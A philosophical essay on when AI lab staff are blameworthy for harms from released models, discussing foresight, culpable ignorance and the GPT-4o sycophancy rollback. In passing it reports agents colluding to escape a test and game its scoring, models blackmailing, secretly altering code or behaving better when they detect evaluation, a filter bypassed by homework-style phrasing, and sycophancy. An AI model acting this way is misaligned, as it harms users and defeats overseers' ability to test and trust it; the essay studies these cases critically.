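Awareness of consequences, the remaining kind, probably decides more cases at a lab than the other three together. Zimmerman and Manuel Vargas have argued that a person is blameworthy for a result only if they foresaw an event of exactly the kind that occurred. Others, including Fischer and Neal Tognazzini, think it is enough to foresee that someone could get hurt.

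Staff at a lab often foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing the instance. Before the launch, the two women might have been able to foresee the following:

| Description of the harm | Evaluator | Pretraining researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Someone could misuse the model | Yes | Yes |
| A criminal could use it to break into an organisation's computers, and people could get hurt | Yes | Perhaps |
| A hospital could cancel operations, and a patient could die | Possibly | Unlikely |
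| This criminal would use the homework trick on this hospital | No | No |

If blame requires the foresight described in the third row, then given what each woman had in mind, the researcher is almost certainly not to blame for the death and the evaluator may not be. If the foresight in the second row is enough, the same facts give the evaluator no excuse based on lack of foresight and leave the researcher's case open.

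If responsibility requires specific foresight, then, oddly, the makers of a product have a better excuse the wider the range of harm it could do. A firm that makes a surgical saw can list most of the ways it might injure someone. But a frontier model can write software, give medical advice and search for flaws in a power station's computers, so its makers are less likely to have pictured any particular accident.

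But a test of general foresight covers too many people. Everyone at the lab, even staff who don't work on the model, knows that someone could misuse it, but that doesn't mean they all foresaw the patient's death. A better test is whether the harm is part of the danger that made the act careless. Tort lawyers use the example of a man who hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it on her foot and breaks a toe. He was careless because the gun might go off, and the broken toe has nothing to do with that. Shipping the filter was careless because criminals might use the model to break into computers that people depend on, and the patient's death is part of that danger. A technician's broken wrist would not be part of it if he had tripped over a cable while replacing the hospital's computers.

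This test suits the evaluator, who could see the danger, but it is less decisive about the researcher, because it isn't clear that adding ordinary code to a dataset was careless.

Dangers also become familiar over time. Before July 2026, someone who set up a cyber evaluation badly could have said that an attack on a real company was a remote possibility. Since the attack on Hugging Face, nobody at a frontier lab can easily say this, even though the next such attack will differ in its details.

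### Systems that nobody can predict

Matthias argues that machines that learn create a responsibility gap. If a programmer writes every rule that a machine follows, she can in principle work out what it will do. When it does damage, either she made a mistake or the operator ignored the instructions. A machine that learns gets its behaviour from examples and experience, and nobody writes the rules it ends up with. Since nobody can predict what it will do, Matthias concludes that its maker and operator lack the control that fair blame requires.

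In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener takes the opposite view, that many people are responsible for harm done by AI and the difficulty lies in dealing with so many of them. But by "responsible" he means answerable, so that others can fairly ask a person to give her reasons for what she did. On his account, someone is answerable for a harm if she caused it and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that type, even if she was not at fault.

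Kiener's main example, borrowed from Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who takes every precaution but, by bad luck, runs over a child. The driver isn't to blame, but people would rightly be appalled if he shrugged and said the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks he owes the parents an account, even if he can only say that he did his best and it was not enough. Kiener bases this on the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that when someone fails to do what she had reason to do, the reason remains as a reason to do the next best thing. For the driver, that is answering to the parents.

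Kiener admits that this argument isn't conclusive. David Shoemaker, who also writes on answerability, denies that the driver is answerable, because the accident does not reflect any judgement of the driver's. Even if Kiener is right, how many people are answerable depends on who had an obligation to guard against the harm. The filter engineer and the evaluator clearly did, because that was their job, but the lab may never have given the pretraining researcher any duty concerning misuse. The patient's family would also find it hard to get the answers they were owed, since the lab's lawyers would probably tell its staff not to speak to them.

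Kiener's account does not close the gap in blame. The careful driver is answerable but not blameworthy, so Matthias could accept the account and still hold that there are harms for which nobody is to blame.

A more direct reply to Matthias is that engineers can often predict enough to be responsible. An evaluator can't tell what a model will do with the next request, but she may be able to say that about three in a hundred dangerous requests will get through. Similarly, a doctor prescribing a drug can't say which patients will react badly but knows roughly how many will, and the unpredictability of the body would not excuse ignoring that figure. Matthias's argument works if responsibility requires foreseeing each specific harm, but it is much weaker if foreseeing the kind of harm and its likelihood is enough.

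When even the rate is unknown, people usually know that they don't know it. In *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026), Altman says of OpenAI's models that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". Someone who says this before a launch can hardly claim afterwards that he had no idea anything could go wrong. OpenAI's strategy of "iterative deployment" also implies that the company expects problems. According to a syndicated article carried by NDTV, it releases each model, learns from its problems and fixes them in the next one.

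An engineer who knows only that a system is unpredictable has a reason to go slowly, releasing a model to a few users first and watching what happens, but she doesn't know what to guard against. In the Hugging Face attack, the people running the evaluation could have foreseen that a model might break out of its test, since evaluators test for that sort of thing. They would have had far more trouble foreseeing how the agents collaborated. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that some 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scoring them and to beat it. If any part of the episode falls into Matthias's gap, it is this collaboration.

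### What tests can show before a release

How much an evaluator can foresee depends on how good her tests are, and a clean result is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose she sends the filter 3,000 dangerous requests phrased as homework and it blocks every one. If the filter's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of a perfect score is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰

When *p* is one in a thousand, this probability is about 5%, so a perfect score makes a failure rate much above one in a thousand unlikely but doesn't rule out a rate slightly below it. If users send the released model 100,000 such requests a day, around 100 a day could still get through. A short testing period further limits what anyone at the lab can know. With time for only 300 requests, she could not rule out a rate ten times as high.

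The calculation also assumes that her requests resemble the ones criminals will send. They may not, because a criminal can keep rewording a request until one version works and then share the wording with friends.

Even a failed test can be hard to interpret. Anthropic's researchers have seen frontier models commit simulated blackmail, secretly change code and assist fraud, according to Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything*. The company treats these controlled experiments as early warnings. They show that a model can behave this way in a staged situation, but not how often it would do so in real use. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave better than they otherwise would. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could tell test transcripts from real use far better than chance,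 though not as well as people could.

The people who check the tests can also fall behind. Eastern Eye reports that Anthropic froze and overhauled part of the infrastructure for its reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, after finding that it was struggling to check new environments as fast as staff created them. An engineer who used one of those environments may naturally have assumed that somebody had inspected it.

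Labs also divide what they know among teams. In the hospital case, the evaluator has seen a few homework requests get through. The filter engineer knows that her filter takes little account of a request's context, and the staff who monitor misuse know that criminals using an earlier model often posed as students. Each of these facts is a minor worry on its own, but anyone who had all three would see that the launch was reckless. This is the problem of many hands applied to knowledge. OpenAI's Safeguards Report is partly meant to collect such facts, but it can do so only if each person recognises that her own fact is worth including.

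An engineer can't be aware of a danger that can be recognized only by combining what her colleagues know, but she can be aware that her own view is partial. Suppose she evaluates a filter and writes "no failures in 3,000 attempts, all written by our team". She is reporting what she knows. If she writes "the filter is secure" instead, she claims more than her tests could show, and people reading her report can't tell that she has done so.

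### What people at the labs say they believe

Some employees of large labs think AI could cause human extinction. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, his colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads research there on alignment (the attempt to make AI systems behave as people intend), posted that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes his posts at length. Hubinger put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was not clearly on track to have one. He wrote that the risk from present models is low, and that he worries about superintelligence arising when AI systems build better versions of themselves.

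Others give similar or higher figures. Palisade Research, a non-profit, has published interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to SMARTmania, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at at least 10%, which he called absurdly high, and Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, compared it to a coin toss. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and says members of safety teams are over-represented. Mary Phuong of DeepMind invited viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her.

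In a broader survey, the research group AI Impacts asked about the chance that humanity would go extinct or suffer a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18%, so a minority must have given much higher figures. The group received 1,489 answers, but only about a tenth of the people it approached responded, and people who worry about the subject may have been more willing to reply. The answers also date from December 2024.

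Many staff disagree with Hubinger. Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë se inteligjenca artificiale mund të*, which retells a BBC report, describes current and former employees of OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind who doubt the warnings. Some answered the BBC with "Lol". Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, said there was no real evidence that models would inevitably pursue goals that lead to people's deaths. At Anthropic, by contrast, one employee wrote of Coxon's posts that "It's what we've all been saying", according to The Straits Times' *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*. We therefore cannot infer what a particular engineer believed from what her colleagues posted. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) reports that Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, says more senior employees are generally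 more concerned. If he is right, the people with the most power over releases tend to be the most aware of this risk.

An engineer can also accept a risk estimate without having it in mind when she acts. Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". A researcher might tell friends at dinner that the chance of disaster is one in ten, and the next morning think only about making her training run faster. Zimmerman holds that to be blameworthy, a person must consciously have the relevant belief when she acts, so the researcher may have an excuse. Others reply that people could then escape blame just by not thinking about what they were doing. On their view, it is enough that she holds the belief and would mention it if asked.

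### What a stated probability shows

An engineer who has put the chance of catastrophe at 10% can't later say that it never occurred to her. Her estimate is much weaker evidence that she thought she was doing wrong, partly because it may not measure anything. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, gave a range of 10–20% and told CNN that anyone who offers such numbers is "really just making a wild guess", as Scribner reports. People also mean different things by "catastrophe", from extinction to the loss of human control over society.

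Hubinger's estimate also covers everything that anyone might build in ten years rather than a single release, and he thinks the risk from present models is low. Someone who shares his views can therefore approve a launch today without believing that it endangers humanity. Nor does sharing the estimate show that an evaluator is aware of the smaller harms the launch could do, because a person can worry about superintelligence without ever considering harms in places like hospitals.

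Whether an engineer believes her own work is dangerous depends on how she thinks the risk would change without it. Suppose two researchers both put the chance of extinction at 10%. The first thinks it would be 10.01% if she stopped working, and the second thinks it would be 9.99% if she did. A hundredth of a percentage point of eight billion people is 800,000. The first researcher therefore believes her work saves 800,000 lives in expectation, and the second believes hers causes as many deaths, though both would give the same answer to a survey that asked for the chance of extinction.

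Most of the insiders who have spoken about this put themselves in the first researcher's position. Nanda says he would leave if he did not believe that his work directly reduces the risks. Marks says he works on safety because "I hope my work will reduce the chance" of such outcomes, which is a little weaker, since people can hope for something without believing it. Someone who is unsure whether the total risk is 10% or 20% can't detect a change of a hundredth of a percentage point. A researcher's belief that she lowers the risk therefore has to rest on an explanation of how her work helps, for example by exposing deceptive behaviour before a release, rather than on her estimate of the total. Other people can examine that explanation.

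Someone who doesn't work on safety can still think that she is acting rightly. The article carried by NDTV lists three reasons that people at the labs give for building systems they fear: the benefits outweigh the danger, nobody can learn to make such systems safe without building them, and a less responsible company would otherwise build them first. A pretraining researcher who sincerely accepts one of these reasons believes that her work is bad in one respect, because it is dangerous, but right overall. On Zimmerman's view, she therefore isn't aware of doing wrong. On Harman's view, she is to blame if the work is wrong, because she is already aware of what would make it wrong, the risk to other people's lives. Whether it is wrong depends on how good her reason was.

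Ghaffary reports in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit in September, does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level. Unlike a probability, that view includes a judgement about what is acceptable. If an engineer agrees with him and still approves a release that she expects to make matters worse, she has come much closer to admitting that she thinks the release is wrong than if she had only given a probability.

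## When not knowing is itself a fault

An engineer who approves a release she thinks is dangerous can't plead ignorance, but many others who work on a bad release can, often truthfully. Suppose the engineer in the hospital example didn't know that her filter let homework requests through. Her lab keeps a list of wordings that criminals have used, and engineers are supposed to test every new filter against it. She skipped this test because it was late on a Friday. When the filter shipped on Monday, she sincerely believed it worked.

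The philosopher Holly Smith described such cases in 1983. A person first fails to improve what she knows, or makes it worse, and later does wrong because of the resulting ignorance (quoted in Timpe, *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility*). Smith called the earlier act the "benighting act". The filter engineer's benighting act was skipping the list, and her later wrong was shipping a filter that leaked.

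Blaming her for the later act because of the earlier one is an example of tracing, which bases blame for one act on an earlier act for which the person met the conditions for blame. People blame drunk drivers this way. A driver may be too drunk to avoid a pedestrian, but he was sober when he started drinking and could have foreseen what might happen.

Tracing blame back to a skipped check works only if skipping it is why the engineer didn't know. If the list contained no homework requests, running it would have given a clean result, and she would have shipped the same filter. She was still careless on Friday, but her carelessness isn't why she didn't know about the homework trick.

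She must also have been able to foresee roughly what skipping the check could lead to. Manuel Vargas thinks tracing fails this requirement more often than people notice. He imagines Jeff, a middle manager who is needlessly rude when he lays off employees. Jeff made himself into a jerk at fifteen because he thought girls liked jerks, and he could not reasonably have foreseen the layoffs then. One reply is that he could have foreseen that he would hurt people in some way. The filter engineer is an easier case, because the list is meant to prevent criminals from getting past the filter.

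### The regress argument

Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen accept tracing but argue that it ends up excusing nearly everybody. Rudy, in *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, sets out their argument using Rosen's example of a surgeon who orders type B blood for a type A patient. She has the blood type wrong because she didn't double-check the chart just before surgery, as standard practice requires. The argument has five steps:

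1. The surgeon did not know that she was doing wrong when she ordered the blood. She is to blame for it only if she is to blame for not knowing.
2. Nobody can simply decide what to believe or remember. She can therefore be to blame for not knowing only because of something she did or failed to do earlier, which here means not checking the chart.
3. Failing to check the chart is an omission like any other, so blaming her for it also requires awareness. She must have realised at the time that she was wrongly failing to check.
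4. She probably just forgot. In that case she is to blame for not checking only if she is to blame for forgetting, perhaps because she never asked a colleague to remind her. The same question then arises about that omission.
5. The chain can end in blame only if it reaches something she did while consciously believing that, all things considered, she ought not to do it.

Philosophers call an act akratic when a person does it against her own judgement. Rosen concludes that "the only possible locus of original responsibility is an akratic act". Such acts seem rare, because people who are about to do wrong usually talk themselves into thinking it is fine. Rosen adds that observers can hardly ever confirm that an act was akratic, since a person who seems to be defying her own judgement may have changed it a moment earlier.

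The filter engineer is to blame for what followed if she thought on Friday, "I really ought to run this list, and I'm not going to", and saw that she might ship a leaky filter as a result. She isn't to blame if she thought, "That list never catches anything", unless she came to believe this through an earlier fault that she recognised as a fault. The second thought seems far more likely. The argument is awkward for a lab because the staff who most easily persuade themselves that a check is pointless have the best excuse for skipping it.

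Rosen and Zimmerman are willing to revise ordinary judgements to fit the theory. Most philosophers think the argument must go wrong somewhere, but they disagree about where.

### Replies to the argument

The most cautious reply is that dormant beliefs, which a person holds without thinking about them, are enough for blame. Zimmerman requires conscious beliefs because he thinks nobody can act on a belief, or against it, without having it in mind. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who goes to the park because she consciously wants a break from work. Her beliefs that the park is pleasant and that her friends often go there can also be among her reasons, even if she isn't thinking about them.

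Alexander Guerrero goes further by arguing that a person can be to blame if she realises that what she is about to do might be wrong and does it anyway, even if her uncertainty isn't her fault. This makes it much easier to blame people at a lab, who often admit that they don't know what a model will do. His view still doesn't apply to someone who never thought of the danger.

Rudy's reply does apply to her. He rejects the assumption that a person controls only what she does intentionally. On his view, the surgeon controlled whether she remembered the chart if she had the ability to remember it and a fair opportunity to use that ability. If she had both and forgot anyway, she is to blame for forgetting, and nobody needs to look for an earlier fault. Rudy assumes that a normal adult has the ability and the opportunity until there is evidence against it. The evidence could be a neurological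 disease, a record of failing in similar situations, or a third consecutive 12-hour shift. (The bad record might not excuse her, because a surgeon who knows she forgets charts should ask someone to remind her.)

Critics object that remembering is something that happens to a person. Neil Levy argues that if an engineer can't control whether her memory works on a given day, whether she remembers is partly chance, and it isn't fair to expect her to succeed by chance. Rudy admits that he has no decisive argument against Rosen's idea of control. He offers his view as an alternative for people who want to keep most of their ordinary judgements about blame. But his view has a practical advantage, because investigators can find out how many hours an engineer had worked and what her instructions were, but not whether she silently defied her conscience.

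William FitzPatrick takes a position between these. He thinks ignorance is culpable if it comes from vices such as laziness, arrogance or overconfidence, and if the person could reasonably have been expected to do better. Levy replies that an arrogant person sees no reason to listen to her critics, so it isn't reasonable to expect her to. Rudy objects that blame doesn't require such vices, since a surgeon of excellent character can still be to blame for forgetting a chart.

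The last reply ties blame, as Strawson does, to a lack of regard for others. An ancient slaveholder who beats a slave shows contempt for him, even if she has never wondered whether slavery is wrong. This is a strong answer to the claim that moral ignorance excuses. It helps less with the filter engineer, because most of its defenders agree that she is to blame only if she knows the facts about what she is doing. Angela Smith disagrees, arguing that forgetting a friend's birthday can itself show a lack of concern.

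Sometimes ignorance doesn't show a lack of concern. The philosopher George Sher describes a mother who leaves the family dog in a hot car while she spends hours sorting out her children's trouble at school. She forgets the dog partly because she cares so much about her children, yet many people would still blame her. If they are right, a lack of concern can't fully explain why some ignorance is blameworthy.

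### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the update "overly flattering or agreeable", a fault known as sycophancy. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published a few days later, gave a much fuller account. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) added the recollections of current and former employees in a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

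Engineers made many versions of the update and narrowed them to a handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. OpenAI then ran A/B tests, which compare how small groups of real users respond to different versions. Users preferred the answers from one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. Most of the company's automated tests of behaviour also looked good.

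The final step was what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves. Some said it "felt" slightly off. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and sycophancy went against OpenAI's own guidelines for its models. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was working on such a test and that Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

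OpenAI says it then had to decide whether the testers' subjective doubts justified holding back an update with good scores, and it chose to launch. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained at once that ChatGPT praised everything, and when one of them jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea "has potential". By Sunday OpenAI could see the problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. On 2 May it said that launching had been "the wrong call".

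OpenAI said the update had not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The developer Simon Willison told Fortune (2025) that people might make important life decisions based on advice meant only to make them feel good. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. But it did not attribute these cases to HH, which was available for only a few days, and Sam Altman said the version OpenAI restored was also too flattering. The public evidence therefore makes it easier to blame someone for a careless release than for a particular injury.

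### Three people who might have known

OpenAI's account names no individuals. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, but they don't report that he made the final decision. The three people below are imaginary, and the table shows what would have to be true for each of them to deserve blame.

| Theory | Tester who spoke vaguely | Engineer who never asked for the missing test | Approver |
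|---|---|---|---|
| Regress argument | She consciously thought it wrong to leave her warning vague | She consciously thought it wrong not to ask | She thought it wrong to launch, or wrong not to ask the testers more |
| Dormant beliefs | She believed that the model flattered people and that this could hurt them, even if she wasn't thinking about it | She believed that flattery was a danger and that no test covered it | She believed that the testers might have found a real danger |
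| Ability and opportunity | She could have described the problem in the time she had | Her job included spotting such gaps, and she could have spotted this one | She could have found out what "off" meant |
| Concern for others | She kept it vague because she didn't care what happened to users | She didn't ask because users' wellbeing didn't matter to her | She cared more about how often users returned than about what the model did to them |

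The tester has the best defence. If all she had was a feeling, then "it feels slightly off" was an accurate report, and she deserves some praise for noticing something the measurements had not shown. Her defence is weaker if she could easily have attached three conversations in which the model praised a terrible plan. In that case her vagueness helped to keep the approver ignorant, although Smith's term covers only people who leave themselves ignorant.

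What the real testers told the people who made the decision is not public. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about the model's tone. But three employees told the New York Times that the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal results. If it did, the testers were less vague than OpenAI's account suggests.

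Whether the engineer is to blame depends mostly on her job. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, writes in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* that the company "definitely should have had tests for sycophancy". His background gives his opinion some weight, but he is criticizing the company rather than any one engineer. The public record doesn't show who was supposed to look for gaps in the tests, or whether anyone had asked for a sycophancy test and been told to wait. OpenAI's own guidelines mentioned sycophancy, so someone whose job was to decide what the launch tests should cover had strong reason to think about it, while an engineer who maintained the coding tests had little.

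Adler also asks what a test would have shown if OpenAI had run one. This matters for tracing, because an engineer who failed to ask for a useless test did not cause anyone's ignorance. A reasonably good test would probably have caught HH, since ordinary users noticed the flattery almost immediately.

The approver has the weakest excuse because she was the least ignorant. By OpenAI's account, the people who decided on the release knew about the testers' doubts and weighed them against the scores. They lacked an explanation for the doubts, but they could have asked for one. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's, Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was overruling the testers on the basis of the automated tests and user trials.

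On Rosen's view, an approver who sincerely thought the scores settled the matter is still excused. Guerrero could blame her if she saw that the testers might have found something harmful, and FitzPatrick could if she was overconfident about numbers. Rudy's view also counts against her, unless she had no real chance to ask. It is less clear that she lacked concern for users, since people liked the model, which is some evidence that it served them well.

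Two missing facts could change this judgement. If testers said "slightly off" about every update, and the earlier updates had turned out fine, the warning carried little information. In March, Altman and other leaders received strange emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. If the approver had heard about these emails, she had much more reason to stop and ask. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement, so an approver who dismissed the same warning today would have less excuse.

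### When the task leaves out the danger

Other engineers worked on HH without judging it as a whole. One change rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. An engineer whose task was to make better use of feedback could do it well and still help produce a sycophantic model.

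She is in a similar position to the programmer in Donald Gotterbarn's example, whose X-ray device came down on a patient. His assignment included everything he needed to move the device to the right height but did not mention the patient. Gotterbarn blames the idea that building technology is ethically neutral, which encourages programmers to treat their work as a puzzle and ignore where people will use it.

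It would be hard to trace the programmer's ignorance to an earlier fault. He may have learned to treat programs as puzzles when he was a student, and he couldn't have foreseen the accident then, just as Jeff couldn't have foreseen the layoffs. The appeal to dormant beliefs doesn't clearly settle his case either. He surely believed that X-ray machines have patients near them, but he may never have connected that belief with a moving arm. Rudy's view doesn't require that he did. If the programmer knew what the device was for, he could have asked what would happen if somebody was underneath it, and nothing seems to have stopped him. He is therefore probably to blame for not thinking of it, though less than someone who thought of it and said nothing. If his employer had told him only that the program moved a motor along a rail, most of the blame would belong to whoever wrote the assignment.

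The feedback engineer could have asked what a model might do to get more approval, and flattery is an obvious answer. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky, because nobody understands every way it can go wrong. But he said this after the rollback, when the risk was easier to see. The engineer also had reason to expect that later tests would catch a problem, and she may not have known how her change would combine with the others. The person who combined the changes was in a better position to ask how they would interact.

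### How much a job can require someone to find out

Nobody can run every possible check. Rudy describes a mother, Jill, who is baking for a children's party and learns by phone that a guest is severely allergic to nuts. She forgets, and the girl has a serious reaction. Rudy thinks Jill is to blame for forgetting, but not for failing to paint a warning above the oven or have her husband text her every ten minutes, since a reasonably careful person doesn't take precautions like those.

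The right amount of checking depends on how bad a failure would be as well as how likely it is. Timpe imagines two equally skilled jugglers in a train station, one juggling borrowed watches and the other glass vials of mustard gas. They are equally likely to drop something, but the second has to think much harder about what happens if she does. Suppose a day's testing has a one in 400 chance of catching a serious flaw that the lab would otherwise miss. An engineer can reasonably skip the test if the flaw would produce a few silly answers, but the day is worth spending if the flaw could shut down a hospital.

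The standard for reasonable checking also rises with experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a programmer who released an early computer worm as an experiment and was surprised by how fast it copied itself. Whether he had been negligent was debatable then, but nobody would accept the same surprise as an excuse today.

An engineer may ask the right question and not get an answer, because labs restrict some test results even among their own staff. She is then not at fault for her ignorance, and whoever withheld the results without good reason is. But she knows that she hasn't seen some results, so if she signs a statement that the model is safe, she can't later say that she assumed they were good. She can avoid this by writing down which results she saw and limiting her approval to those.

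Some people choose not to know something, for example so that they will have an excuse. Thomas Aquinas called this "affected ignorance". An executive who tells staff not to put their worries in writing may be doing this, and so may an engineer who never opens a report because it could delay her project. Even the regress argument might not excuse them, since a person who arranges not to know something often realises that she ought to find out.

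When people at a lab don't check something, it is usually because they trust a colleague to do it. This is usually reasonable, since a launch would be impossible if everyone repeated everyone else's tests. Trust becomes a fault when a person has evidence against what her colleague says and keeps it to herself. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking military aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Crews on two nearby warships had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but their captains didn't dispute the cruiser's identification because they thought its advanced defence system gave its crew information they lacked. An evaluator who has seen a safety filter fail is in a similar position if she says nothing because she assumes the safeguards team knows better.

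Trust can also make two checks worse than one. Suppose a careful reviewer misses 20% of serious flaws. Two careful reviewers working independently would both miss only 4%. But if each relaxes because the other is also checking, and so misses half the flaws, 25% get past them both. Each can truthfully say that she relied on a competent colleague, but that is a poor excuse if neither asked what the other had tested, because asking would have taken a minute.

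## Where comparisons with ordinary users of technology break down

Like most people, engineers at a lab rely on machines as well as colleagues. A driver doesn't know how the software in her brakes works, and an office worker can't check the arithmetic in his spreadsheet program. If a hidden fault in either product hurts somebody, few people blame the user. The filter engineer could say she is in the same position, because other people trained the model, nobody fully understands how it arrives at an answer, and she used it in the normal way.

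The engineer can make this argument without claiming to be powerless, since drivers have a great deal of control over their cars. She only has to claim that people who work with a complicated system may assume the parts they can't see are working until they have a sign that they aren't. Nobody could drive or write software without assuming this. Anyone who wants to hold the engineer to a higher standard than the driver has to explain how she differs.

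### A driver, an operator and a judge

Suppose a driver's brakes fail and her car hits a cyclist. If she had the car serviced on time and noticed nothing wrong, she has a complete excuse. If the pedal had felt soft for a week, she doesn't, because her responsibility traces back to her decision not to visit a garage. She couldn't see inside the brakes in either case, but in the second she ignored a sign of trouble. An evaluator who has watched the filter let homework requests through has also had a sign of trouble.

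The Therac-25, a radiation machine that overdosed six patients in the 1980s, gave its operators too many warnings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one operator testified that the machine often displayed cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. She got used to ignoring them, and so failed to notice when the machine was about to give a patient an overdose. Leveson and Turner's investigation found several facts in the operators' favour. A message might be just the word "malfunction" and a number that the manual didn't explain, and an operator could resume treatment by pressing a single key. One operator had been taught in training that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was practically impossible.

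The operator may still deserve some blame for ignoring the messages, but the people who designed them deserve more, because they made ignoring them seem normal. Only the manufacturer could make the messages clearer, though an operator could ask for this.

The makers didn't always know more than the users. At a hospital in Tyler, Texas, in 1986, a physicist and an operator repeated the steps that had led to an overdose until they could produce the same error at will. It appeared when the operator corrected a mistake in the settings very quickly. The manufacturer's engineers had failed to reproduce the error. But the physicist and the operator couldn't repair the defect. They could only stop using the machine and report what they had found.

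A judge who receives a computer's estimate of how likely a defendant is to reoffend has a different problem. The encyclopedia describes a 2016 analysis of about 7,000 defendants, in which a civil society organisation found that one widely used score predicted reoffending poorly and seemed to be racially biased. The company behind the score disputed this. Whoever was right, the judges who used the scores did not fully understand them, partly because the formula was a trade secret.

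A judge who relies on a score he knows he doesn't understand has a weaker excuse than a driver who relies on her brakes. The driver has to rely on her brakes once she is on the road, but the judge can give the score little weight. If he treats it as decisive anyway, he is responsible for doing so. A launch approver who receives one overall safety score for a model is in a similar position to the judge, except that she can usually ask her colleagues how they calculated it.

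### What an engineer can change and a user can't

| | Driver | Therac-25 operator | Judge | Filter engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses each use | Yes | Partly, since a doctor prescribes the treatment | Yes | No |
| People at risk from one decision | A few | One patient | The defendant and possible victims | Anyone who uses the model, and anyone they affect |
| Power to redesign | None | None | None | Over her own filter |
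| Power to withdraw | Can stop driving her own car | Can stop a treatment | Can disregard the score | Can hold back the filter or ask for the model's withdrawal |
| Knowledge of defects | How the car feels, and what a garage tells her | Error numbers | Almost none | Test results, and perhaps reports from many users |
| Settled norms of care | Many | Hospital procedures | Rules on evidence and sentencing | Few outside company policy |
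| Other people's free acts before the harm | Usually none | Usually none | The defendant's later choices | A customer's or a criminal's choices |

The engineer has much less control than the driver over any particular use. She doesn't know when a criminal is typing a request, and she can't step in to stop him. OpenAI made a similar argument in a lawsuit over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, saying it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That may be correct about a single conversation, but a safeguards engineer can make a whole class of conversations less dangerous without knowing about any particular one.

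An AI engineer has far more control than any user over the ways everyone can use a model. A lawsuit over the death of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy, concerns this kind of control. Wan's parents allege that ChatGPT drew up a plan for her to come off her seizure medication. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, their lawyers point to OpenAI's public rules for its models. These treat refusing to reproduce copyrighted text as a firm limit that users can't override, but give less authority to the guidance on medical advice. The lawyers argue that OpenAI could have set an equally firm limit on prescriptions. The allegations are unproven, and such a limit would also deprive some people of useful answers about their medicines. Only people at OpenAI could have set it, whether or not it was a good idea.

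The number of users also changes how much care is reasonable. OpenAI says more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health every week. If an engineer makes a small change that raises each person's weekly chance of getting a dangerous answer by one in a million, about 300 more people will get one every week. No user could notice a change that small. Even if the old version never gave such an answer, the engineer would have to check a week of conversations from about three million people to have a 95% chance of finding a single case.

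An engineer whose small change harms 300 people a week is not 300 times as blameworthy as a driver who injures one person. An equally small improvement would spare 300 people a week. But an extra hour of checking is worth far more from her than from a user, so it is fair to expect more of it. Having been as careful as anyone is with a computer is therefore a poor defence for her, though it is a reasonable one for an office worker.

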